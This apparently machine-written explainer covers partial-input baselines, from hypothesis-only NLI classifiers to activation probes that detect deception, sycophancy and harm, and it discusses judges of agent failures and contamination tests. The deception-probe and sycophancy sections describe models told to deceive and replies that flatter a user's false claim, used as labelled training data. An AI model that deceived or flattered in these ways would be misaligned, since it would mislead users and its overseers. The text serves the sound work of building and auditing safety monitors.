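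### Editing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

A high partial-input score doesn't show that a full-input model ignores the rest of the input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and on δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, the extra sentence "He is browsing a menu" makes the hypothesis less likely.

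The researchers trained partial-input and full-input versions of RoBERTa on each dataset. The partial-input model received only the target sentence, which is the hypothesis in SNLI and the extra sentence in δ-SNLI. (A table header labels this input as the context, but according to the text, the model does not use the context.) The partial-input model scored 70% on SNLI and 65% on δ-SNLI, compared with 91% and 82% for the full-input model.

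They then selected test examples that were likely to contain cues. An example qualified if either the partial-input RoBERTa or a full-input bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and short phrases, had predicted its label correctly. For each selected example, one researcher left the target sentence unchanged and rewrote the context so that a different label became correct.

In one SNLI example, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field. The hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", contradicts it. A new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so it entails the same hypothesis. A model that predicted contradiction from the hypothesis alone would make the same prediction for the new premise and be wrong.

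The final set had 600 examples, half from each dataset. The SNLI half included 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes. The other researcher labeled the edited pairs without seeing the old or new labels, and agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI. The full-input RoBERTa, with no further training, had these accuracies on SNLI:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
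|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On δ-SNLI, it scored 76% when the edit turned a weakening sentence into a strengthening one and 75% in the other direction.

RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI averaged about 73%, so it often used the premise even when the hypothesis contained a misleading cue. But it got only 21 of the 50 neutral-to-entailment examples right, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. RoBERTa may have kept treating an added detail or purpose as a sign of neutrality even after the new premise confirmed it.

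As a control, Srikanth and Rudinger ran full-input bag-of-words classifiers on the edited examples. The classifiers scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on δ-SNLI, well below chance, so the edits had not introduced simple word cues that revealed the new labels. The selection rule partly explains these low scores. Many examples were in the set because a bag-of-words classifier had predicted their original label, and such a classifier would tend to predict the same label after the edit.

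The experiment shows that a model trained on data with strong cues can still learn to use the premise, but not that the cues are harmless. RoBERTa scored 18 points lower on the edited SNLI examples than on the ordinary test set, although some of that drop may be because the hand-written premises are harder than the original captions.

### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, devised a similar test that requires no hand editing. They take an example that the model has labeled entailment or contradiction and replace its premise with that of another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so the model should change its answer. They measure the model's attentiveness to the premise as the share of answers that change.

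Deleting the premise would be simpler than swapping it, but a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when given a single sentence. It may also behave oddly when the premise is replaced with an "unknown word" symbol, as in the 2018 experiment, whereas a swapped premise is at least an ordinary sentence.

The method assumes that random pairs are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each of ten datasets and found that the correct answer had changed in 92% to 100% of them. In SNLI, only 70% of the swapped pairs were neutral, because its captions describe similar scenes and annotators assume that "a man" in both sentences is the same man. The researchers therefore left SNLI out, so their results cannot directly confirm or refute those of Srikanth and Rudinger.

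They tested twelve fine-tuned models on the text datasets, four of which are shown in the table below. RTE and WANLI are inference datasets, and SQuAD 2.0 is a reading comprehension dataset that includes unanswerable questions. For SQuAD 2.0, the partial-input baseline received only the question, and the attentiveness test swapped part of the question-passage pair.

| Dataset | Majority class | Best partial-input baseline | Attentiveness of full-input models |
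|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | 48.3% | 55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| MultiNLI | 35.4% | 61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33.4% | 98.5% | 97.6–99.5% |

On MultiNLI, models kept their original answer 18% to 53% of the time, even though the new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. This is evidence that they relied on the hypothesis for some of their predictions. On SQuAD 2.0, the partial-input baselines scored higher than on MultiNLI, yet the full-input models almost always changed their answers.

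The high question-only score on SQuAD is poor evidence of a strong cue in the original data, because it may come from the way the researchers built the baseline. They inserted the candidate answer into a random passage, where it may be easy to find because it doesn't belong. One model scored 98.5% on this version but only 89.6% on the real task.

Accuracy can also rise while attentiveness falls. When GPT-3 received nine labeled MultiNLI examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Adding swapped pairs to T5-large's fine-tuning data raised its attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its accuracy at 89.3%. But a model can pass this test by relying on word overlap, because unrelated sentences share few words. T5-large may have learned to recognize unrelated pairs without getting better at inference.

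Models may also keep using partial-input strategies on multiple-choice tests when they have the full input. Balepur and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often contained the same strategies whether the models had the question and answer options or only the options.

### Information that a probe uses and the model does not

An activation probe and the language model it is applied to may use different information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a language model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe trained on the model's final-layer activations recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the chance rate. A good probe score therefore shows that the activations contain information about the label, but further tests are needed to show whether the language model acts on it.

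The training data also affects what the probe itself uses. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes linear probes trained on features from image models whose weights stayed fixed. The task was to recognize ten kinds of object. The researchers varied how reliably an image's texture predicted the label during training, then tested the probes on images where texture and object pointed to different labels:

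| How often texture predicted the training label | Accuracy on conflicting images | Answers that followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The image features still contained information about the object, but the probes stopped relying on it as texture became a better predictor. Similarly, a language model's activations could represent harm well while a probe learns an easier cue from its training set.

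### Four tests for judges of agent runs

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, combine several of these ideas into four tests. They study benchmarks in which a language model judge must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Finding the error often seems to require comparing steps. For instance, an agent may say it is ready to put a book on the sofa when an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book.

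**Input restriction** is a partial-input baseline. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without the task or the other steps, and picks the step with the highest score. They first used it on 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's creators had caused each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step.

The classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. Using only the agent's written reasoning, the classifier also found the faulty step in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another agent, smolagents. A classifier can therefore score high on these benchmarks without comparing steps.

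The classifier may have detected traces of how the creators injected the errors, or the mistakes may be obvious. In one faulty step, the agent argues that a CD can replace the cellphone it was told to find, which a careful reader could recognize as wrong without seeing the other steps. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

ALFAgent also had a cue that could be used without reading the text. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error, so a rule that chose the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 of 311 runs.

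**Cue following** tests whether a judge uses such a cue. Xu and Gao kept the error in place but filled the later, empty reasoning fields with plausible text about the task. The reasoning now ran to the final step, step 30. They then measured how often the judge's answer moved there and how much accuracy it lost. The judges included language models without special training and two small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, each in two training runs:

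| Judge | Original accuracy | Accuracy after moving the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |
| One-step word classifier | 100% | 91.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly chosen the last step with reasoning in 361 cases, and none of these answers moved to step 30 when text was added. The fine-tuned judges had beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but the added text lowered their scores by between 31 and 99 points. The text was somewhat distracting in itself, since it lowered the word classifier's score by 9 points even though that classifier couldn't tell where the reasoning stopped. This distraction explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

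Few of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30 either (at most 8.4% in any training run), and most of the wrong answers landed on other late steps. The drop in accuracy showed more clearly that these judges depended on the cue. A researcher who checked only whether answers followed the cue to its new position would have missed how much they depended on it.

**Residual accuracy** is a model's accuracy on the examples that a partial-input baseline gets wrong. The scores on "hard" SNLI examples in the 2018 studies were residual accuracies. Xu and Gao relate this measure to overall accuracy by counting two kinds of disagreement. The gains, G, are the share of all examples that only the judge gets right. The losses, L, are the share that only the baseline gets right. Then

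judge's accuracy − baseline's accuracy = G − L

because examples that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out.

Their results on AFTraj, a benchmark with 163 failures, show why both numbers matter. A word classifier that received only the current turn was right on 82 failures, and so was GPT-4.1:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 right | 36 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 wrong | 46 | 35 |

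G and L are both 46/163 (28.2%), so the overall scores are equal. But GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 56.8%, so the two methods succeeded on largely different examples.

A high residual accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. In 168 runs of a video agent, a rule that ignored the content and always chose the last step missed 45 errors. GPT-4.1 found 27 of these, a residual accuracy of 60%, but it missed 39 errors that the rule found, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than the rule's. On ALFAgent, residual accuracy against the word classifier is undefined because that classifier made no mistakes.

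**Aggregation** tests whether a ranking depends on the mixture of examples or the choice of score. AFTraj contains 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones, which the agents produced on their own. The methods include a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, which read the whole run up to the current turn:

| Method | Injected failures | Natural failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-turn word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
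| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |

The probe came first overall because about two-thirds of the failures were injected. If w is the share of injected failures, its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in percentage points is

13.9w − 23.6(1 − w)

The two methods tie when w is 63.0%, just below the benchmark's actual share of 66.3%. With equal weight on both kinds of failure, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead by 4.9 points.

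The comparison with Qwen3-8B itself is more informative about the probe. When prompted as a judge, Qwen3-8B found natural failures almost twice as often as the probe trained on its activations. The probe's training set contained 421 runs with injected failures and 217 with natural ones, which may have led it to learn features of injected errors. But all the coding failures were injected, while most of the agentic failures were natural, so the probe may instead have been better at coding runs. On the 68 agentic failures, its accuracy was 45.5% for injected ones and 37.0% for natural ones, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

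The choice of score can also hide a real difference in performance. In Aegis, another benchmark in the audit, the task is to identify which agents in a group made errors. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 identified the exact set of faulty agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone.

### Position and length as baselines

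*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail settings. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

These high scores came mainly from how the benchmark defined an error. Many agents gave up without having made the goal unreachable. Their runs have no decisive wrong step, so the label marks where the agent gave up, usually near the end. The researchers replayed 596 failures and in only 66 found a step that made the goal unreachable. On failures with a confirmed step like this, the last-step rule fell to near chance.

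They therefore recommend reporting a method's lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best rule based only on position. They select this rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other, so that it isn't tested on the examples used to choose it. Across 30 comparisons, six methods had a reliable positive lift after correction for multiple tests. All six were judges of mathematical solutions, where position was a weak cue.

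Naagarajan and Streif also tried to detect whether a run had failed. Their detector measures how far the agent's activations are from their average on successful runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length, 0.716 for the number of steps and 0.551 for a text baseline that compares the agent's messages with those from successful runs. After adjusting for length, its AUROC fell to 0.679, so length explained part of the detector's success, but some signal remained.

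The text baseline was sensitive to which model played the customer, an apparently minor choice. With GPT-4o in that role, the text baseline's AUROC was 0.805, slightly better than the activation detector's 0.781. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with an open model, the text baseline fell to 0.547, close to chance, while the activation detector rose to 0.810.

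## How to withhold part of the input from an activation probe

The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 took text as input, so deleting the premise removed it completely. An activation probe takes activations that a language model has computed from the text, so a researcher can cut part of the input before or after the model runs. *Withholding text* means deleting part of the input before the language model processes it. *Selecting tokens* means running the language model on the whole input and giving the probe the activations at only some positions. The two methods can produce very different baselines.

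### What each activation can depend on

Chat models such as Llama and Gemma process text from left to right. A mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the activation of the current one, but never from later tokens. In the notation of *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. For a prompt followed by a response, this means:

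| Activations at | Can depend on the prompt | Can depend on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | yes | no |
| Response tokens | yes | yes, up to that token |

A prompt-only baseline is therefore easy to build. A researcher can run the model on the whole exchange and keep only the activations at the prompt tokens, which the response doesn't affect.

Reading only the response's activations also fails to withhold the request. When a model answers the question about the neighbor's Wi-Fi with "Sure!", the activation at "Sure" can depend on "neighbor" and "without the password", so a probe that reads only this token may still be detecting the request.

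In principle, the whole prompt can survive in this way. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different inputs almost never produce the same activation at the last token. Their proof covers standard left-to-right models with randomly chosen starting weights, before and after training. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a text from one layer's activations at every position. It works from the first token onward, trying tokens from the vocabulary until the activation matches. These results show that the information is present, but not that a linear probe can use all of it.

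Selecting tokens can thus exclude only text that comes after the selected tokens. Braun (2026) uses this in *Excess Separability* to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark. Activations after an answer can reflect how well the model answers, which training on the benchmark would improve, so the probe uses only activations from the text before the answer.

To exclude the prompt from a response probe, a researcher must delete it and run the language model again. This makes a response-only probe awkward to deploy, since the chat model never processes the response without the prompt. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. When Cunningham and colleagues looked for a design that needed less compute, they studied only the prompt classifier, partly because it processes the same text as the chat model and can share its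 computations.

### Identical responses with opposite labels

The training set that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built for *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* shows how much information a response token can carry. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the two examples in each pair have the same assistant response, a factual statement, but one instructs the model to be honest and the other instructs it to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received.

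Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt the set from 306 true facts. In one pair, the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) describes the assistant as "honest" in one version and "deceptive" in the other. They confirm that nothing else differs within a pair. The user asks for a fact, and the response begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They cut the statement short so that the assistant could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only the response, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in this example.

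A real response-only baseline would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these data. Without the instruction, the two examples are the same text, so the language model produces the same activations and any probe gives them the same score. Yet on facts held out from training, three of the five probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained reached an AUROC of 1.000, and the other two scored 0.996 and 0.948. All of the signal that let these probes tell the examples apart came from the instruction, through attention.

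Bajwa and Poesio excluded the system prompt's tokens because the word "deceptive" would make the task trivial. The probe can't use the activation at that word, but it can still use the word's effect on later activations. Their design is meant to capture this effect as a sign of the model's intention to deceive. But the training score alone can't show whether the probe detects such an intention or just that the model was told to be deceptive.

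Two of their test sets help, because their pairs differ in opposite ways:

| Test set | What differs within a pair | Prompt alone | Response alone | Best of the five probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | system prompt | may reveal the label | 0.5 | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying | response | 0.5 | may reveal the label | 0.706 |

In AI Liar, as in the training set, the situation in the system prompt determines whether the same answer is honest or deceptive. In Roleplaying, the situation and question stay fixed while the answer changes. One would expect a probe that had mainly learned to respond to the context to score lower on Roleplaying, as this probe did. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a much larger model, so this kind of training can produce a probe that also responds to the answer. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference.

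Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the selected tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the selected tokens for only 0.6%. One option for the tokens was to use only the chat template's markers and none of the words in the response. The small effect of token selection makes sense if every selected position carries information about the instruction.

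Restricting a probe to the response can also hide the opposite problem, in which the response reveals the label without the prompt. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on sycophancy, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and asks what the assistant believes. A reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim and candid if it states the truth. Some candid replies agree with a professor who is right, so agreement alone doesn't determine the label. But whether the reply is true does determine it, so a classifier that can tell true replies from false ones could label them without the professor's claim. A response-only baseline would measure how well this works.

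### Template tokens, pooling and what replaces the prompt

Before a chat model processes a conversation, software adds markers that show where each turn begins and ends. A probe that reads the markers between the prompt and the response is a prompt-only probe, because those markers come before the response. A marker at the end of the response can carry information about both the prompt and the response.

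These markers are the same in every example, but their activations differ. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes requests, the markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. They removed the markers because these weakened the signal in the average. Braun also warns that template tokens add a large constant component to activations. A researcher who compares a partial-input probe with a full-input probe therefore needs to treat the markers the same way for both.

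Averaging over all tokens creates another difficulty. If the prompt has n_p tokens with average activation h_p, and the response has n_r tokens with average activation h_r, the overall average is

h = (n_p × h_p + n_r × h_r) / (n_p + n_r)

When a probe averages over a 180-token prompt and a 20-token response, the response contributes 10% of the average. Deleting the prompt removes the response tokens' context and also raises their weight from 10% to 100%. The probe's score could even go up, although the probe receives less information.

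An intermediate version separates these effects. The researcher runs the model on the full exchange but averages activations over only the response tokens, then deletes the prompt, reruns the model, and averages over the same tokens. Each token has the same weight in both averages, so the difference between the two runs shows what the prompt contributed to the response activations.

The best way to combine tokens also depends on the data. In the sycophancy set, a reply's last few words usually determine its label, and probes on the last token did best, with the top one reaching an AUROC of 0.879 on new arithmetic examples. In high-stakes conversations, the evidence is spread through the text, and the best probe averaged over all tokens. It scored 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the better last-token probe. A method of combining tokens chosen for full exchanges may therefore put the partial-input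 baseline at a disadvantage. Using validation data to choose the method separately for each kind of input is fairer.

Some probes are trained on the activations at a token that the developer has added. Cunningham and colleagues appended a question asking whether the input contained harmful biological information, and trained a probe on the question's last token. Because this token comes after the whole input, its activations can depend on any part of it. A researcher would therefore have to delete text before the question to make a partial-input version.

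Deleting the response leaves a normal input, since a chat model always processes the prompt before it writes anything. Deleting the prompt leaves an answer to no question. There are several ways to fill the gap:

| In place of the prompt | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaves no trace of the prompt | The conversation starts with the assistant |
| An empty user turn | Keeps the usual markers | Users rarely send empty messages |
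| The same neutral request every time | Looks like a conversation and can't reveal the label | The response usually doesn't fit the request |
| A random prompt from another example | Uses realistic requests | Adds noise and odd mismatches |

The random prompt must be chosen without regard to the label, or it could reveal the answer. Trying two of these replacements would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

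A low score on partial input is harder to interpret for an activation probe than for the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018. Those classifiers could adjust all their weights to isolated sentences, whereas training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. A low response-only score might mean that the responses contain no cue, or that the language model processes isolated responses in a way that makes the cue harder for the probe to detect. A text baseline trained on the same responses can help distinguish these explanations. If it scores well and the probe doesn't, the responses do contain a cue.

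### Retraining the probe or only shortening the test

The four-step procedure from 2018 trains a new classifier on the shortened examples. It is quicker to keep the full-input probe and shorten only the test examples, but this answers a different question:

| Training input | Test input | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | Shortened | Whether the remaining text contains a cue that a probe can learn |
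| Full | Shortened | How well one existing probe works when part of the input is missing |

Suppose a probe trained on full exchanges has an AUROC of 0.93. A new probe trained and tested on responses alone gets 0.83, while the original probe gets 0.61 on the same responses without their prompts. The responses therefore contain a cue that the new probe uses. The original probe may have depended on the prompt, or deleting the prompt may have changed the activations in ways that didn't occur in its training data.

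If the original probe had kept a score of 0.92, that would have shown that it did not need the prompt to rank these examples. Shortening only the test inputs is therefore most informative when the score stays high.

The choice of score matters too. Suppose that deleting the prompt adds the same list of numbers, d, to every activation. The probe's value before the sigmoid becomes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

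Every example's value moves by the same amount, w·d, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if w·d is −3, an example's value of 0.8 drops to −2.2, and its estimated probability of harm falls from 0.69 to 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe would miss it. Accuracy could collapse even though the probe still separates the two groups as well as before.

When the data come in pairs, retraining also requires keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the train-test split. If one of the two Pluto examples is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a response-only classifier can memorize the statement's label in training and give the same label to the test example, whose correct label is the opposite. Its score could then fall below chance. Bajwa and Poesio kept pairs together when they chose which layer to probe.

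### The full comparison

A partial-input baseline for probes has to answer two questions: how much the missing text matters, and how much the activations help. This calls for six scores. The ones below are invented AUROCs for a response label, with a new classifier trained for each:

| Text provided | Text baseline | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Response | 0.80 | 0.83 |
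| Prompt and response | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The difference between the two scores in a row measures how much the activations help when both classifiers have the same text. With the full exchange, the gain is 0.09, perhaps because the activations encode the language model's interpretation of the response in context. With the prompt alone, they may also contain information about what the model is about to do.

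Comparing scores within a column shows how much the added text helps. Adding the prompt to the response raises the probe's score by 0.10 but the text baseline's by 0.04. The language model may have combined the prompt and response in a way that a simple text classifier cannot. A word-counting classifier can't learn that "Sure!" is harmful after one request and harmless after another, just as the linear classifier couldn't solve the nine code-word pairs. A stronger text baseline, such as a language model fine-tuned on the exchanges, would show whether the probe's larger gain requires the probed model's activations.

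The gap between the full-input probe (0.93) and the prompt-only text baseline (0.70) is hard to interpret because they differ in both input text and type of classifier.

Now suppose that a researcher runs the model on the full exchange, gives the probe only the activations from the response tokens, and gets a score of 0.91. If the researcher reports this as a response-only score, the prompt seems to add only 0.02. If the researcher deletes the prompt before running the model, the score is 0.83, so the prompt adds 0.10.

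The text baseline needs as much care as the probe, since a weak baseline makes any probe look good. Braun combines four kinds of features:

- short sequences of characters;
- simple measurements such as length, punctuation and the share of digits;
- the average of the token embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token before the model's first layer;
- how predictable the text is to a separate language model.

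The averaged embeddings are especially useful for comparison because they have the same format as an activation but contain nothing that the model computed from context.

### Usable information and conditional probing

The language model computed the activations from the text, so in ordinary information theory they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. The gain of 0.09 should therefore be impossible over a perfect text classifier.

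Real classifiers are limited in what information they can use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares an encrypted document with a readable copy. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but someone without the key can use only the copy. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that takes such limits into account. Under this definition, computation such as decryption can create usable information.

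The measure starts with a set of allowed classifiers, V, such as all linear probes. Let Y be the label and R the input to the classifier. The remaining uncertainty about the label is

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f(Y | R) for any classifier f in V

Here f(Y | R) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 1 has an uncertainty of 0 bits, and one that always gives it 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The usable information in R is the reduction in uncertainty from knowing it:

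I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without R. The choice of V matters. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, activations can contain a great deal of information about a label and still offer little to a linear probe if they encode it in a highly nonlinear way. This is why a response token can identify the whole prompt without letting a linear probe judge whether the prompt is harmful.

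To find out what activations add to a baseline, researchers often subtract one score from the other. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, for instance, subtract what the question alone reveals from the score of a hallucination probe. If A is the activations and B the baseline's features, subtraction estimates

I_V(A → Y) − I_V(B → Y)

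This can miss a real contribution when A and B are useful for different examples. Suppose half of a set of requests are bluntly worded, the other half are disguised, and half of each kind are harmful. The text features identify the label of every blunt request but give no information about the disguised ones, and the activations do the opposite. Each source leaves 0 bits of uncertainty on one half and 1 bit on the other, an average of 0.5 bits. Each therefore provides 0.5 bits of usable information, and the difference is zero. The activations seem to add nothing, although a probe with both sources could label every request correctly.

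Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both sources. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline features joined to the activations, and another on the baseline features joined to a list of zeros. The gain is

score(B and A) − score(B and zeros)

If the score is the average log-probability of the correct label, this estimates

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A)

In the example, the text features leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty and both sources together leave none, so the activations add 0.5 bits. The zeros only keep the input the same length. Hewitt and colleagues note that a probe trained on B alone would also work.

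Subtraction and conditional probing can give different results on a real model. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The baseline was the word's embedding, which doesn't depend on the sentence. Between the first and second layers after the embeddings, the gain over this baseline fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits with subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that later layers lost information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they mostly lost what the embedding already provided, while information from the context lasted into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends.

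For a harm probe, B can be the text baseline's features and A the activations from the full exchange. Suppose the combined probe in the invented comparison has an AUROC of 0.95. It beats the text baseline by 0.11, more than the 0.09 from subtraction. These gains are in AUROC, not bits of information. The same method can measure what the prompt adds to the response, with B as the activations from the response alone and A as the activations at the same tokens with the prompt present.

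### The noise that subtraction adds

A baseline score is an estimate, and so is the difference between two scores. Braun's study of benchmark contamination shows how much this can matter. Braun trains probes to separate *suspect* benchmark items, which may have been in a model's training data, from *reference* items, which were not. If the probe succeeds, the model may have memorized the suspect items, or the two sets may simply differ as text. On WikiMIA, a common test set for this problem, a classifier with no access to the tested model reached a balanced accuracy of about 86%, where chance is 50%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups.)

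The obvious correction is to subtract the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's. Braun tested this on simulated activations in which the model had memorized nothing. A sound test would wrongly report contamination about 5% of the time. The actual rate depended on how many features the baseline had:

| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False reports of contamination |
|---|---|---|
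| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

Adding features made the baseline worse, because it had only a few hundred examples from which to learn their weights. The weaker baseline made the probe look better. Adding thousands of word counts to a text baseline for harm could have the same effect. A researcher can guard against this by using validation data to choose the number of features and the strength of regularization, which limits the size of the weights.

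Braun's final method compares how accuracy changes from layer to layer, so that the text baseline cancels out. It also subtracts a *placebo* baseline, which comes from training probes to separate two groups of reference items that the model has not memorized. The placebo shows how ordinary differences in text appear across the layers.

Braun applied the method to models whose developers had deliberately added randomly chosen items from a benchmark called PIQA to the training data, so the added items and those left out should not have differed as text. One of four tests seemed to detect contamination, with a p-value of 0.0075. Oddly, that test used a model trained on each added item 7 times, while the tests on a model trained on them 50 times found nothing significant.

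The placebo baseline explained much of the apparent success. This baseline depended on a random split of the reference items, but the original test treated it as exact. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the results expected by chance. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun withdrew the finding.

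The general rule for the difference between two scores, a and b, is

variance(a − b) = variance(a) + variance(b) − 2 × covariance(a, b)

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If they vary independently, it is zero, and subtracting a baseline always adds noise. In the invented comparison, suppose that over repeated training and testing, the standard deviation is 0.02 for the full-input probe's score and 0.03 for the text baseline's. The standard deviation of their difference is √(0.02² + 0.03²), or about 0.036. The gain of 0.09 is then 2.5 standard deviations above zero, rather than the 4.5 we would get by treating the text baseline as exact.

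Testing both classifiers on the same examples can reduce noise in the comparison, since an unusually easy test set tends to raise both scores. But resampling only the test examples misses the variation from training. In Braun's simulations, a test that kept the fitted probe fixed produced false positives in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for one that retrained the probe each time.

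Comparisons between gains are noisier still. The prompt added 0.10 to the probe's score and 0.04 to the text baseline's, a difference of 0.06 that depends on four estimates. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for each probe score and 0.03 for each text score, and all four scores vary independently, the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.05. The activations' apparent advantage in combining prompt and response could easily be due to chance.

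## Prompts alone: predicting what the model will do before it answers

In safety work, the closest match to a hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier that receives only the prompt and predicts the response label. It can do better than chance because models refuse some kinds of request more reliably than others. A text classifier can learn this pattern from the words of the prompts. A probe on the last prompt token might learn the same pattern, or it might detect what this particular model is about to do. A high score alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

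### Guard models without the response

Mishra and colleagues tested five safety classifiers on their corpus of prompt-response pairs from seven models. DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2 are small models that screen prompts for attacks. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are language models that judge both prompts and responses, and LAYA is a small decision model. The researchers tested each one with and without the response, before and after fine-tuning it on their response labels. These are the AUPRC scores on the test set, where chance is 0.036:

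| Classifier | Original, prompt only | Original, prompt and response | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Without fine-tuning, most of the classifiers performed close to chance on prompts alone. This is unsurprising because prompt labels and response labels often disagree. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe, so a filter that flagged all of these prompts would correctly predict an unsafe response at most 7% of the time.

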